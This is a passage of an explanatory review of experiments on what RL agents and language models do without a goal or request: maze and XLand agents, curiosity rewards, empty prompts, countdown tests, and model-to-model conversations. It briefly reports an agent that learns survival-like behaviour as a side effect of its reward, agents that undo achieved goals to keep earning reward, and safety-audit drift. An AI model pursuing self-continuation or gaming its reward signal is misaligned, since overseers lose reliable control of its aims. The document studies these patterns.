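Here s_t is the target square, t is the number of steps needed to reach it, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of making the required move a in state s. For instance, if a path's three moves have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the measure is its cube root, 0.71. Taking the root keeps long paths from scoring low just because they are long.

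Squares further from the route to the top-right corner tended to score lower. So without its target, the agent headed by default for the area where the cheese had been in training. The measure covers only direct routes, so it would not detect wandering or searching.

Mini and colleagues also used the empty mazes to look for the mechanism. One layer of the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the maze's layout. In 11 of these channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was. When the researchers set a single number in one of these 11 channels to 5.5 in mazes with no cheese, the agent became more likely to walk to the matching place. In 13 × 13 mazes, the path measure averaged 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must also process cheese in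 ways they hadn't found.

The researchers could also do the reverse and make the agent ignore cheese that was there. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running with cheese in view. The agent often behaved just as if the cheese were gone, although in a few mazes the match was poor. A separate edit made the agent more likely to go to the corner. Both edits still worked when applied together, which suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner partly separately.

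Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". The word "goal" is partly justified, because the network represents a location and can find a way to it through mazes it has never seen, which is more than a fixed reaction to a stimulus. But its pursuit of cheese depends on a signal that cheese is present, so it is not a standing drive. Without that signal the agent heads for the corner, and with a false signal it goes to a place with no cheese.

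### What the XLand agents did after succeeding

An agent can also run out of things to do because it has already succeeded. Success ends the episode in CoinRun and the cheese mazes, but not in XLand, DeepMind's family of simulated three-dimensional worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how an XLand agent receives a description of its goal, such as having a black pyramid near a yellow sphere, and earns reward for every moment the goal is met. The agent can't perceive the reward, so it has to work out from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

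In one episode, the goal was to have a black cube and a yellow cube each near a purple one, but not near each other. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds, it happened on an arrangement that satisfied the goal, inspected it, and left the cubes as they were. In another game, the agent had to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope. It often trapped the sphere between its body and a wall and stood still for the rest of the episode.

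The researchers had noticed a recurring pattern of activity in the network when the agent was in a rewarded state, which they call "content". In the episode with the cubes, the agent stopped even though this pattern did not appear in its internal estimates, so the pattern can't be what makes an agent stop.

The way reward worked in training is enough to explain the stillness. Once the goal holds, moving an object can only risk losing the reward. The first two generations of XLand agents trained under a different rule:

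r'_t = | r_t − r_{t−1} |

Here r_t is the ordinary reward at time t, either 0 or 1, and r'_t is what the agent earned under this rule. Holding a satisfied goal earns nothing because the ordinary reward isn't changing, so to keep earning, the agent has to undo the goal and achieve it again. The rule was meant to make agents explore, and it did. They obtained at least some ordinary reward in 91% of test tasks, but scored poorly in many of them. If one of these agents dismantled its own work, or a later agent stood still, it would be doing what had earned reward in training, though an observer might think the first agent restless and the second satisfied.

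One XLand agent had a goal but no obvious way to reach it. It needed to get to a pyramid on an upper floor in a world with no ramp, and its training had never included such a world. The agent looked around and then began to throw objects. One slab came to rest against the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place with a gadget and used it as a ramp. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* suggests that the throwing was either a search for a hidden ramp or a general habit of stirring things up when the agent doesn't know what to do. If it was a habit, it might also appear in an agent with no goal at all. The researchers didn't test this, since the goal stayed in the agent's input. They also chose these episodes as interesting cases, so the episodes don't show how common such behaviour is.

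### Agents trained to be curious

All the reinforcement-learning agents described so far were trained on a reward for some external result. Researchers can also leave that reward out of training and give the agent an intrinsic reward, calculated from its own experience. "Without reward" then means without a game score, since the agent still receives intrinsic reward at every step. These agents are a useful comparison because the experimenters know what disposition they were trying to create.

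Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in this way in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Alongside the policy, they trained a second network to predict what the agent would see next. The reward was the predictor's surprise:

r_t = −log p( φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t )

Here x_t is the current observation, a_t is the action, and φ(x_{t+1}) is a compressed description of the next observation. The agent received a reward of about 0.01 if the predictor had given the actual result a probability of 0.99, and about 3 if the probability was 0.05. In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted and actual descriptions, ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖², where f is the predictor. This is equivalent to the probability-based reward, up to a constant and a scale factor, if prediction errors follow a bell curve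 of fixed width.

Because the predictor keeps learning, frequently visited places become predictable and stop producing reward. The choice of φ also matters. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, perhaps because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Predicting descriptions from a network with random, untrained parameters worked surprisingly well.

Burda and colleagues also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because this signal can reveal what the game rewards. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent rewarded only for each moment it stays alive can score highly. Without the signal, death only returned the curious agent to the start of the game. The agent still learned to avoid dying, because the start was the part it had seen most often and could predict best. An agent can therefore learn what looks like self-preservation without any reward for survival,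 as a side effect of a reward for something else.

Agents using one type of learned description scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using random descriptions did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot developed something like walking. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that the game program broke down.

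These results depend on how people design games. In Breakout, hitting bricks earns points and also makes the remaining pattern more complicated, so an agent that seeks surprise also scores. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers generally put new things where they want players to go. In games where surprise doesn't lead to points, curiosity doesn't help, and in a few games, apparently including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

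Curiosity of this kind also has a well-known flaw, the noisy-television problem. Suppose a television jumps to one of 30 equally likely channels whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can give each channel only a 1/30 probability, so the agent receives a curiosity reward of log 30, or about 3.4, for every press, however many times it presses. Exploring a new corridor may give a larger reward at first, but soon gives almost none. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward for reaching the last room as well as the curiosity reward. The television slowed learning drastically, though in long runs some agents eventually learned to reach the last room consistently.

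Such an agent is disposed to seek unpredictable results, which in most rooms would lead it to explore. But an observer who watched it press the button for hours could easily conclude that it liked television. So even when researchers build a drive on purpose, the resulting activity may be a poor guide to what the drive is.

### Does the drive survive training?

Burda and colleagues measured their agents during training. Even when they moved a Mario agent to a new level, they kept training it with the curiosity reward. In a test of a finished agent, the prediction error, like a game score, would no longer affect what the agent does. The agent would keep the routines that curiosity had produced, such as entering doors and avoiding death. But it would not leave a room because the room had become predictable, only if something on the screen prompted it to leave.

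An experimenter could test this by fixing the television to a single channel, so that pressing the button no longer produces any surprise. An agent still in training should gradually stop pressing. An agent that has finished training and has no memory could not tell that the picture had become predictable, and might keep pressing for as long as a television was on the screen. The drive during training depends on the predictor and the parameter updates as well as the policy, and the policy alone may contain little more than habits that once led to surprise.

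Research in 2026 has mostly focused on improving the training signal. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a study of curiosity in robots, describes methods that reward improvement in prediction rather than prediction error. One method compares the current predictor with a slowly updated copy of itself. Watching a television that shows random images then brings no reward in the long run, because the current predictor does no better on it than the old copy. The method in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) instead learns how much error to expect and rewards departures from that level.

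*Curiosity-Critic* tests such methods in a 30 × 30 grid. In half the cells, the agent sees 200 random binary pixels that change on every visit. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total error can't fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. A method does well if the agent learns to predict the other half of the grid and isn't drawn to the random half. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) tested a different kind of exploration reward in a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region, and the agent still visited every part of the grid.

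The most extensive comparison is in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026). They trained agents with 24 intrinsic rewards, using a common design in which each agent builds a model of its world. They then trained a separate policy for an assigned task inside that model and measured how well it did before it had gathered any experience of its own. Curiosity-based rewards did best overall. In simulated bodies whose joint positions the agent could read directly, many of the methods matched training on the task itself. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, the best method reached 51% of the performance achieved by training on the task, and plain prediction error was among the strongest rewards. These scores measure how useful the exploring agent's experience was for later tasks, not what that agent would do if left alone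 after training.

Other intrinsic rewards produce quite different behaviour. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews one called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next:

E(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S' | S = s)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S', and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so the value is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so only three results are possible and the value is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An agent trained on this reward would tend to leave the corner, but Belikov points out that it might then stay in a fairly small area with many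 reachable states. Such an agent could look idle while doing what it was rewarded for, so inactivity doesn't prove that a drive is absent.

Comparisons with language models need care. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that it is usually a mistake to describe language-model agents as curious, as people often do. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, improves these predictions through interaction, and chooses actions because it expects to learn from them. What it learns must also outlast the current context, and for open-ended curiosity it must choose its own questions. A language model's parameters are fixed during use, and retrying, searching or sampling more widely changes only what the model is shown or how its output is drawn. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model might do some of this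 learning within its context. If they are right, an agent that explores a folder by opening every file has not yet been shown to be curious.

### What removing the goal can show

A removal test is good for identifying which cue controls a behaviour. If the agent acts the same without the coin, the coin wasn't controlling it. One test rarely identifies the cue, because other candidates remain. Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall to rule out the wall as the cue, and even then "go right" and "go away from the start" both fit the agent's behaviour. A level mirrored from left to right would help separate them. Removal can also create images unlike any in training, as with the agent jumping at the end of its level, and a change in behaviour may then only reflect confusion.

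The test is much weaker at distinguishing a drive from a habit, because both can explain either result. If the behaviour continues after the target is gone, a drive may be sustaining it, or a remaining cue may be triggering a habit. If the behaviour stops, the habit may have lost its trigger, or an agent with a drive may have detected that its target was no longer available.

Langosco and colleagues tried to make a related distinction by calculating the probability that a path through a 20 × 20 grid came from an "agent" rather than a "device". An agent heads for some particular square, with occasional random moves, while a device follows a fixed rule. They applied the calculation to paths they had constructed themselves. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random.

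The first result depends on what a device can observe. In this calculation, a device's only input is the type of cell directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. It has no information about its own position, so it can't follow a simple rule like "from anywhere, go to the top-right corner". If devices could use their position, a habit of going to the corner would explain the path as well as a goal would. The calculation separates competent movement towards a place from aimless movement, as intended, but it can't show why the agent goes there.

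A more informative experiment would hide the target while leaving it attainable. For example, the agent could see the cheese at the start, and then the cheese could be hidden but left in the maze. An agent pursuing the cheese should go to where it had been or look for it, while an agent that only reacted to the sight of cheese should stop. Neither the CoinRun agent nor the maze network could pass this test, whatever it had learned in training, because neither has a memory to store a target that has left the screen.

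## What do language models produce when there is no request to answer?

A language model without a request still has some text to process, even if only the markers that open a conversation, just as a maze agent still has a maze when the cheese is gone. Researchers have given models an empty prompt, given them only a countdown to read, and connected them to copies of themselves. Depending on the model and the setting, the output can look like work on a task, an expression of mood, or a repeating loop.

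### The empty prompt

A chat model rarely receives a bare string of text. Its developer wraps every conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark who is speaking. In Meta's Llama 3, one group of tokens opens the user's turn, the user's words follow, and another group closes that turn and opens the assistant's:

input = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post

Here q is the user's request, T_pre and T_post are the markers before and after it, and ⊕ joins text end to end. Normally, software supplies the markers, a person supplies q, and the model writes the reply.

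In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave models only the part of the chat template that comes before the user's request. Llama 3 wrote the missing request, then the token that ends a turn. When they put this request into the full template, the model answered it. They wanted a cheap way to make training data, and collected 4 million requests with answers from two sizes of Llama 3.

The model writes a request when given an open user turn because its post-training included many conversations in this format, and users nearly always ask for something. Over half of the larger model's requests were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics, much as in real use. A Chinese system prompt produced requests in Chinese. The method even works on models whose post-training scored only the replies, not the users' words. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models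 still learn what requests look like. Either way, a request for travel tips produced like this is a prediction about users and isn't evidence that the model is interested in travel.

Where the input stops determines whose words the model writes. Kwon and Zou left out the template and gave sixteen models one of 36 short openings, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. The models continued these openings as many kinds of documents. When the same openings appeared inside a template, the models often replied by briefly asking what the user meant. For example, "Let's think step by step." could get the reply "What would you like to think through step by step?"

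When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, an informal analysis reported that they invented programming problems without being asked and solved them at length. Kwon and Zou's samples are better evidence of this tendency because they come from a systematic comparison. Programming and mathematics made up just over half of the GPT-OSS text, but only 22.7% of the text from Alibaba's Qwen models and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. One GPT-OSS sample describes "a known problem from the USACO (maybe)", a programming competition. The task is to find the lowest-weight path between two numbers in a network that links each number to its multiples and factors. The sample then discusses a method and outlines the code. Claude Opus 4.5, which rated the difficulty of such texts, placed 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming output in the two hardest of four levels, compared with 27.6% of Llama's.

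The models appear to be continuing a task that nobody set. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes OpenAI as saying that it post-trained them with reinforcement learning on written reasoning, using a method similar to the one for o3. A model that has been rewarded for working through hard problems may well produce another when the context gives it little else to do, though only a comparison of the model before and after that stage could confirm this. The openings may also have contributed, since six of the 36 were phrases like "Let's break this down.", which often come before a worked solution. Kwon and Zou found that the style of opening shifted the topics somewhat, but the differences between model families remained when they split the openings at random.

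What a model writes about most often doesn't reliably show what it prefers, or even what it is good at, so GPT-OSS's frequent writing about programming doesn't establish that programming is its favourite subject. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, yet according to Kwon and Zou it isn't necessarily worse than the other families on legal tests. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes between a model that, when told to think of a food, spreads its probability over many foods and one that has settled on haggis or pizza before writing its first word. The second model will name the same food nearly every time, which would look like a preference, but a lopsided probability distribution is enough to produce that consistency.

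Base models have had no post-training, so they have no assistant habits. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared text that two small model families generated from an empty string with text they generated after 1,000 tokens of a real document. The base models' text was closer to their training data when they started from an empty string. This resemblance faded as the passages grew longer, so the models weren't simply reciting that data.

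Models given an empty prompt sometimes get stuck in a loop. Kwon and Zou counted a sample as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the text. By this measure, 6.8% of samples were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. In over 96% of the degenerate samples, the repetition continued to the length limit. One GPT-OSS sample alternated between "You're welcome!" and "Thank you!", repeating both sides of a polite farewell. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing of a text settled into two alternating versions. That work attributes the pattern to next-word prediction reinforcing itself, since each repetition in the context makes another one more likely.

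A model can produce both the invented problems and the loops without a goal that lasts beyond the sample. A likely opening starts the pattern, the text written so far keeps it going, and the next sample starts afresh. An agent with a lasting goal of solving programming problems would do something to get more of them or to find out whether its solutions were right. A model completing a single text has no way to do either, so the empty prompt couldn't reveal such a goal even if one existed.

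### Ten hours with nothing to do

In *Does AI Get Bored?* (September 2025), Tim Kellogg told models that they had 10 hours, that there was nothing to do, and that they could use the time however they wanted. After that, the only reply they received was the time remaining, such as "7 hours and 0 minutes to go". Kellogg measured time by how much text the model wrote. GPT-5 had a budget of 100,000 tokens for the 10 hours, so writing 30,000 tokens used up three hours.

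Many models fell into what Kellogg calls collapse, a long series of messages that were nearly identical or meant the same thing. DeepSeek V3 kept asking whether the time referred to an event and offering to set a reminder. The table gives his own judgements of how far each model collapsed.

| Model | Collapse | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None in some runs | A programming language, stories, poems |
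| GPT-5 nano | Mostly | Self-help plans, stories |
| gpt-oss (both sizes) | Yes | Self-help plans, code for a countdown clock |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Questions about the user's needs |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | Poems, stories, drawings of clocks |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | Offers of help |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Mostly | Programming problems for the user |
| DeepSeek R1 | Partly | Calculations with the time, encouragement |
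| Qwen3 80B (both versions) | Always | Confused replies |

DeepSeek R1 sometimes broke out of giving short, assistant-like replies. In one turn, it planned for more than five pages how to convert the string "9 hours and 36 minutes to go" into minutes. Kellogg, with some hesitation, calls such stretches meditation because they stayed on one theme in varied wording. R1 then returned to short replies before starting another calculation. In one GPT-5 conversation, the model invented a stack-based programming language, wrote a five-part story, and practised memory exercises, following its own plan throughout.

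Kellogg suspects that the difference comes from training models to work as agents, because R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason, did better than V3, which shares its base model. He also thinks size may matter, since GPT-5 nano got stuck more than GPT-5 did. But these are impressions from reading transcripts, and they are sometimes inconsistent. He describes GPT-5 nano as unable to escape collapse in the text, but writes in his summary table that it "surprisingly" escaped.

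The clock also gives an advantage to models that write long replies. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token reply moves the clock by 72 seconds, so a model that writes replies of that length receives about 500 almost identical messages, while one that writes 10,000 tokens at a time receives ten. Short replies fill the context with repetition, which makes further repetition likely, whereas a long reply gives the model more of its own material to build on. This may explain some of the gap between GPT-5 and the models that collapsed. An experimenter could check by sending every model the same number of countdown messages, whatever the length of its replies.

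The repetitive replies look like a loop, and a human reader may see boredom in them. Kellogg gives each reading to an invented character. One sees a restless child asking "are we there yet?", and the other sees only the most likely next words. In some runs, Kellogg let models search the web, draw pictures or jump through the simulated time. This is a partial test for boredom, since a bored person would probably welcome something to do. Most models ignored the tools for most of the conversation, and when they did search, they often looked for news or activities to offer the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 did jump through time by their second or third message, as someone tired of waiting might. But that was so early in the wait that trying out an unfamiliar tool is an equally good explanation.

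GPT-5's routine, by contrast, looks like a task, and it is a self-assigned goal in the sense used here because Kellogg never asked for a programming language. But his opening message invited the model to fill the time, and the plan stayed in the conversation, where the model could read it before every reply. That is enough to explain why GPT-5 kept to the project. To show a standing drive, GPT-5 would have to return to a similar project without the plan or the invitation. Kellogg found that other GPT-5 conversations went less well even with the same invitation.

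### Two copies of Claude

For the May 2025 system card, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them only a minimal, open-ended prompt and each other's replies to respond to. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, in most conversations, they were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space in place of sentences.

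The counts come from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of nearly 96 times per conversation. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% and "love" in 95%. Emoji use was less uniform. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but it appeared in only 16.5% of them, and a single conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical conversation.

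In another version of the experiment, the copies could end the conversation at any time. They did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually before any of the spiritual material. This is close to the stopping test for a drive, and the result counts against one. The interest in consciousness appeared in both versions, but the bliss depended on a scaffold that kept prompting them for another reply. Anthropic also showed Claude the transcripts and asked for its view. Claude judged that such conversations ought to continue, although the copies had ended theirs when given the choice.

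The drift also occurs when the model has a task. In automated safety tests, where an auditor gave Claude specific tasks or roles, the model reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One transcript begins with plans for a criminal network and ends with phrases from Zen Buddhism. But all of these interactions were long and gave the model its own earlier words to build on, so the drift's appearance in such different settings may not reflect a standing drive.

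Anthropic had not trained for any of this. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, Sam Bowman of Anthropic recalls that he and his colleague Kyle Fish had seen transcripts of such behaviour online before he saw it in the company's experiments, but they hadn't been sure what the transcripts were.

### Why the conversations drift

If tiny biases accumulate, as Astral Codex Ten proposes, the growth can be fast. Suppose, for illustration, that each message is 5% more effusive than the one before. After 60 such steps, the messages would be about 19 times as effusive (1.05⁶⁰ ≈ 18.7). This explanation requires only a small bias at every step, not a preference for the end state. It also fits the early endings, because seven turns leave little time for growth. It doesn't explain why Claude's bias would be spiritual.

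*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* considers an explanation based on how agreeable conversations develop. With every turn, the speakers refer more to the conversation itself, hedge less and contradict each other less. A statement like "everything is one" is hard to contradict, so two models that avoid disagreement could end up making such statements without any special interest in religion. If this explanation were complete, though, most agreeable models should end up making them.

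A model may not need a second speaker to produce claims of experience. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that a single model also produced structured claims of this kind when prompted to keep attending to its own processing. That prompt supplied the topic, while Claude's copies reached it from an open invitation. But the copies were two AI systems with nothing to discuss except each other, which also strongly suggested the topic.

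Another theory comes from *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), by a researcher writing as aryaj, with Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. In the discussion below the post, aryaj suggests that long unguided conversations take a model so far from its training examples that its assistant training wears off and it behaves more like a base model, which easily falls into repetition. Early training checkpoints of the open model OLMo looked like this. The theory fits commercial models less well, because much of what they repeat is typical assistant talk. Ko and Geiping, reviewing earlier work, describe an almost opposite possibility, that post-training never fully defines the assistant's character, and that without a human to respond to, the character settles into whatever manner training reinforced most.

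The spiritual conversations are the strongest case for calling the output a mood. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* tested whether their effect carries over to other questions by placing a finished conversation before a survey or a set of dangerous requests. After such conversations, models described the world as safer and more alive, and were less inclined to explain it mechanistically. Most models that had room to improve also gave safe answers to more of the dangerous requests. However, the framing prompt alone changed some of the answers. In one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers, so the spiritual content may explain little of the improvement.

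If this is a mood, it is stored in the transcript, and the model cannot continue it without the old conversation in its context. A person's mood can likewise pass without having had an aim.

### Where other models end up

In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj and colleagues ran many models for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts, and the conversations ended differently. GPT-5.2 built systems. In one conversation, two copies worked through successive versions of a "Growth Contract", a plan for career projects, and each asked the other for details of a job that neither had. When the researchers started GPT-5.2 on the subject of climbing, the copies discussed how gyms grade their routes and ended by exchanging the lines "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale." Grok descended into word salad.

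Those lines would be hard to contradict, which fits the explanation based on agreement. The explanation based on an amplified habit fits the growth contracts better. Each copy acts as an assistant and tries to find out what the other needs. Neither gets an answer, so they keep planning, and the exchange looks like work on a task even though neither has supplied one.

Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less often. In one conversation, two copies agreed that they had finished, said goodbye and then sent each other blank messages, until one observed that trading silence was the same loop in its final form. The conversation would presumably have ended at the goodbye if the scaffold had allowed it. A commenter on the post questioned the set-up because the copies seemed to know from the start that they were two AIs, which they would not have learned from the stated system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant").

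Another commenter measured the repetition by compressing the saved conversations, since repeated text takes up less space. Conversations from Trinity Large, an open model, compressed 57-fold and those from Llama 3.3 70B 34-fold, compared with about 11-fold for GPT-5.2 and 12-fold for Opus 4.5. The figures are rough because longer files tend to compress better, but they separate models that repeat themselves word for word from those that stay on one theme but keep changing the wording.

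In the post's most demanding test, the researchers tried to forbid the behaviour. They gave GPT-5.2 rules against designing frameworks, writing code, numbering versions and several related habits, and told it to talk like a person. The two copies began by talking naturally about days that feel busy and alike. By turn 22, one copy was offering a choice of keywords that would lead to a particular ten-minute exercise, and the last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph. In three runs with the same rules and climbing as the topic, the copies stayed on climbing, although they analysed falls as chains of cause and effect.

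One test for a standing drive is whether a behaviour returns despite instructions against it. The behaviour here passed that test, but it was a way of replying, in which the model broke a matter into steps and offered the next one. It did not aim at any particular result, and introducing a topic was enough to change what it was applied to. One reader proposed treating the endings of these conversations as preferences, since only the model steers them. Another replied that people will finish a bowl of crisps in front of them even if, on reflection, they would rather not. Similarly, small tendencies at each step can lead a conversation to an ending that nothing in the system was trying to reach.

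Ko and Geiping looked at endings more formally. They had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, usually with one copy for and one against, and turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style. The topics make this a weaker test of behaviour without a task, although the same pattern appeared when both copies had the neutral role of discussant. To measure whether each model has an ending of its own, they calculated:

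S(A) = min over B ≠ A of d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final messages from their own centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final messages and those of another model, B. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as a sign of separation.

That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups already contains the spread of both:

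d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the centres)²

Two models with the same centre and spread would therefore score 2 without being separated at all, so the scores of around 2 that several models had prove little by themselves. The plotted conversations are better evidence because they start in a shared region and move apart over successive turns, and repeated runs of the same model end in similar places.

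When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the endings changed, so they depend partly on the exchange. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners. The choice of input also matters. *mapping llm attractor states* found a sensual cluster in DeepSeek V3's output, but about a fifth of the input conversations were already close to pornographic.

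*Worldviews in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached a spiritual ending. In five conversations of 60 messages each, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, and assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases that end in spiritual convergence and symbols. A judge with a fixed list of phases may fit a different kind of ending into the nearest one. Even so, the two Claude models ended differently, so an interest in spirituality is probably not part of Claude's character as such.

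Newer Claude models seem to drift toward spiritual behaviour less. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the welfare chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), lists a reduction in this behaviour compared with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and describes its meaning as uncertain. The comparison comes from automated audits, so it isn't directly comparable with the 200 free conversations of 2025. In an informal weekend test, *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, two Claude instances told to talk either argued about which of them was the real Claude or worked out that they were running in a scaffold and greeted the human behind it.

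According to the Mythos summary, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 amplified negative emotion from turn to turn in simulated conversations, but Mythos Preview did not. If Mythos Preview also amplifies enthusiasm less, Astral Codex Ten's explanation would predict a decline in spiritual endings. Training aimed at the spiritual language itself could have produced the same decline. To find out, researchers could repeat the 2025 conversations with the new model and measure how much each reply amplifies the one before it.

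## What do agents with tools do when told to do what they want?

When told to do what it wants, an agent with tools and a memory can save a plan and return to it, write files, or ask a person a question, as well as continue a text. Researchers have let such agents do as they please in a bare loop with a notebook, on an otherwise empty computer, and in a shared online workspace that has run since April 2025. Most of these agents stayed busy, often in ways typical of their underlying model. But each set-up also gave them reasons to stay busy, so it is hard to tell how much of this behavior came from the model itself.

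### Eighteen runs with a notebook and an operator

Szeider's September 2025 study describes this behaviour in the most detail. It covers six models, each run three times for ten cycles. In each cycle the agent reasoned, called tools and wrote a final response, which the system prompt described as "a private note to yourself in the next cycle".

The agent could write, read, search and delete entries in a memory that lasted for the whole run. It could also message a human operator, who never wrote first and whose answer came back as the tool call's result. Another part of the program compared the agent's reflections across cycles and sent it a notice if they became too similar, though Szeider reports that this rarely happened within ten cycles.

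Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. The agent built projects in seven runs, experimented on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in the other seven.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy | Messages to operator per run | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.15 |
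| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

The patterns overlap. One Opus run counted as philosophy included experiments in forgetting, and a Gemini run in the same group turned its ideas into something it called a "Generative Hypertext Engine". Szeider himself says that Grok's one project, a set of emotions written as memory functions, had philosophical undertones. He does not report having a second person sort the runs, so a few could reasonably have been put in a different group.

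### One run of each kind

The o3 agent that invented an ant-inspired algorithm spent its first two cycles on how ants find routes and how programmers copy them. In the standard method, simulated ants leave a chemical trail, or pheromone, on good routes. The trail evaporates over time, and later ants favour the routes where most of it remains. In cycles 3 to 5, while going through ways this can fail, the agent proposed a negative pheromone as a penalty. Its formula divides by

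1 + τ_n^γ

where τ_n is the amount of negative pheromone on a route and γ sets how strongly it repels. With no negative pheromone the divisor is 1, so nothing changes. With τ_n = 3 and γ = 2 the divisor is 10.

In cycles 6 and 7, the agent analysed a case with only two routes and worked out when the trails would settle. It also connected the idea to reward shaping, which adds extra signals to reinforcement learning, and described negative pheromone as a soft "shield" against hazardous actions. It wrote an experimental plan and a script in cycles 8 and 9, then checked the script by hand in cycle 10. It listed four bugs, including a possible division by zero, which it had earlier praised its formula for avoiding. The run proceeds much like a research paper, from background through theory to experiment, so each step would be a natural continuation of the last for a model trained on many papers.

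The operator gave the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent a good deal of help in reaching the experiment where it failed to predict its own next action. The agent first asked about its purpose. The operator answered that the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them", and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. In cycles 3 to 5 it asked for examples. The operator supplied some and mentioned the controversy over emergence in AI, and the agent applied the idea to itself. In cycles 6 and 7 it combined these answers into a description of itself and asked whether an agent could predict its own emergent behaviour. It tried and failed to do so in cycles 8 and 9. In cycle 10 it made a fairly safe prediction, given what had just happened, that it would use its memory before messaging anyone.

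In its first cycle, a Claude Opus 4.1 agent wrote that it was both the experiment and the experimenter. It planned to study the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. In cycles 2 to 4 it compared its identity to a jazz improvisation, then moved on to Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns, and to Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof. When the operator challenged the connection to Gödel, the agent conceded that it tended towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories of consciousness and chaos. Near the end, it asked what would count as winning the "game" it was playing with the operator. The operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal", and the agent ended by writing about how being finite creates meaning.

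### Were these stable dispositions?

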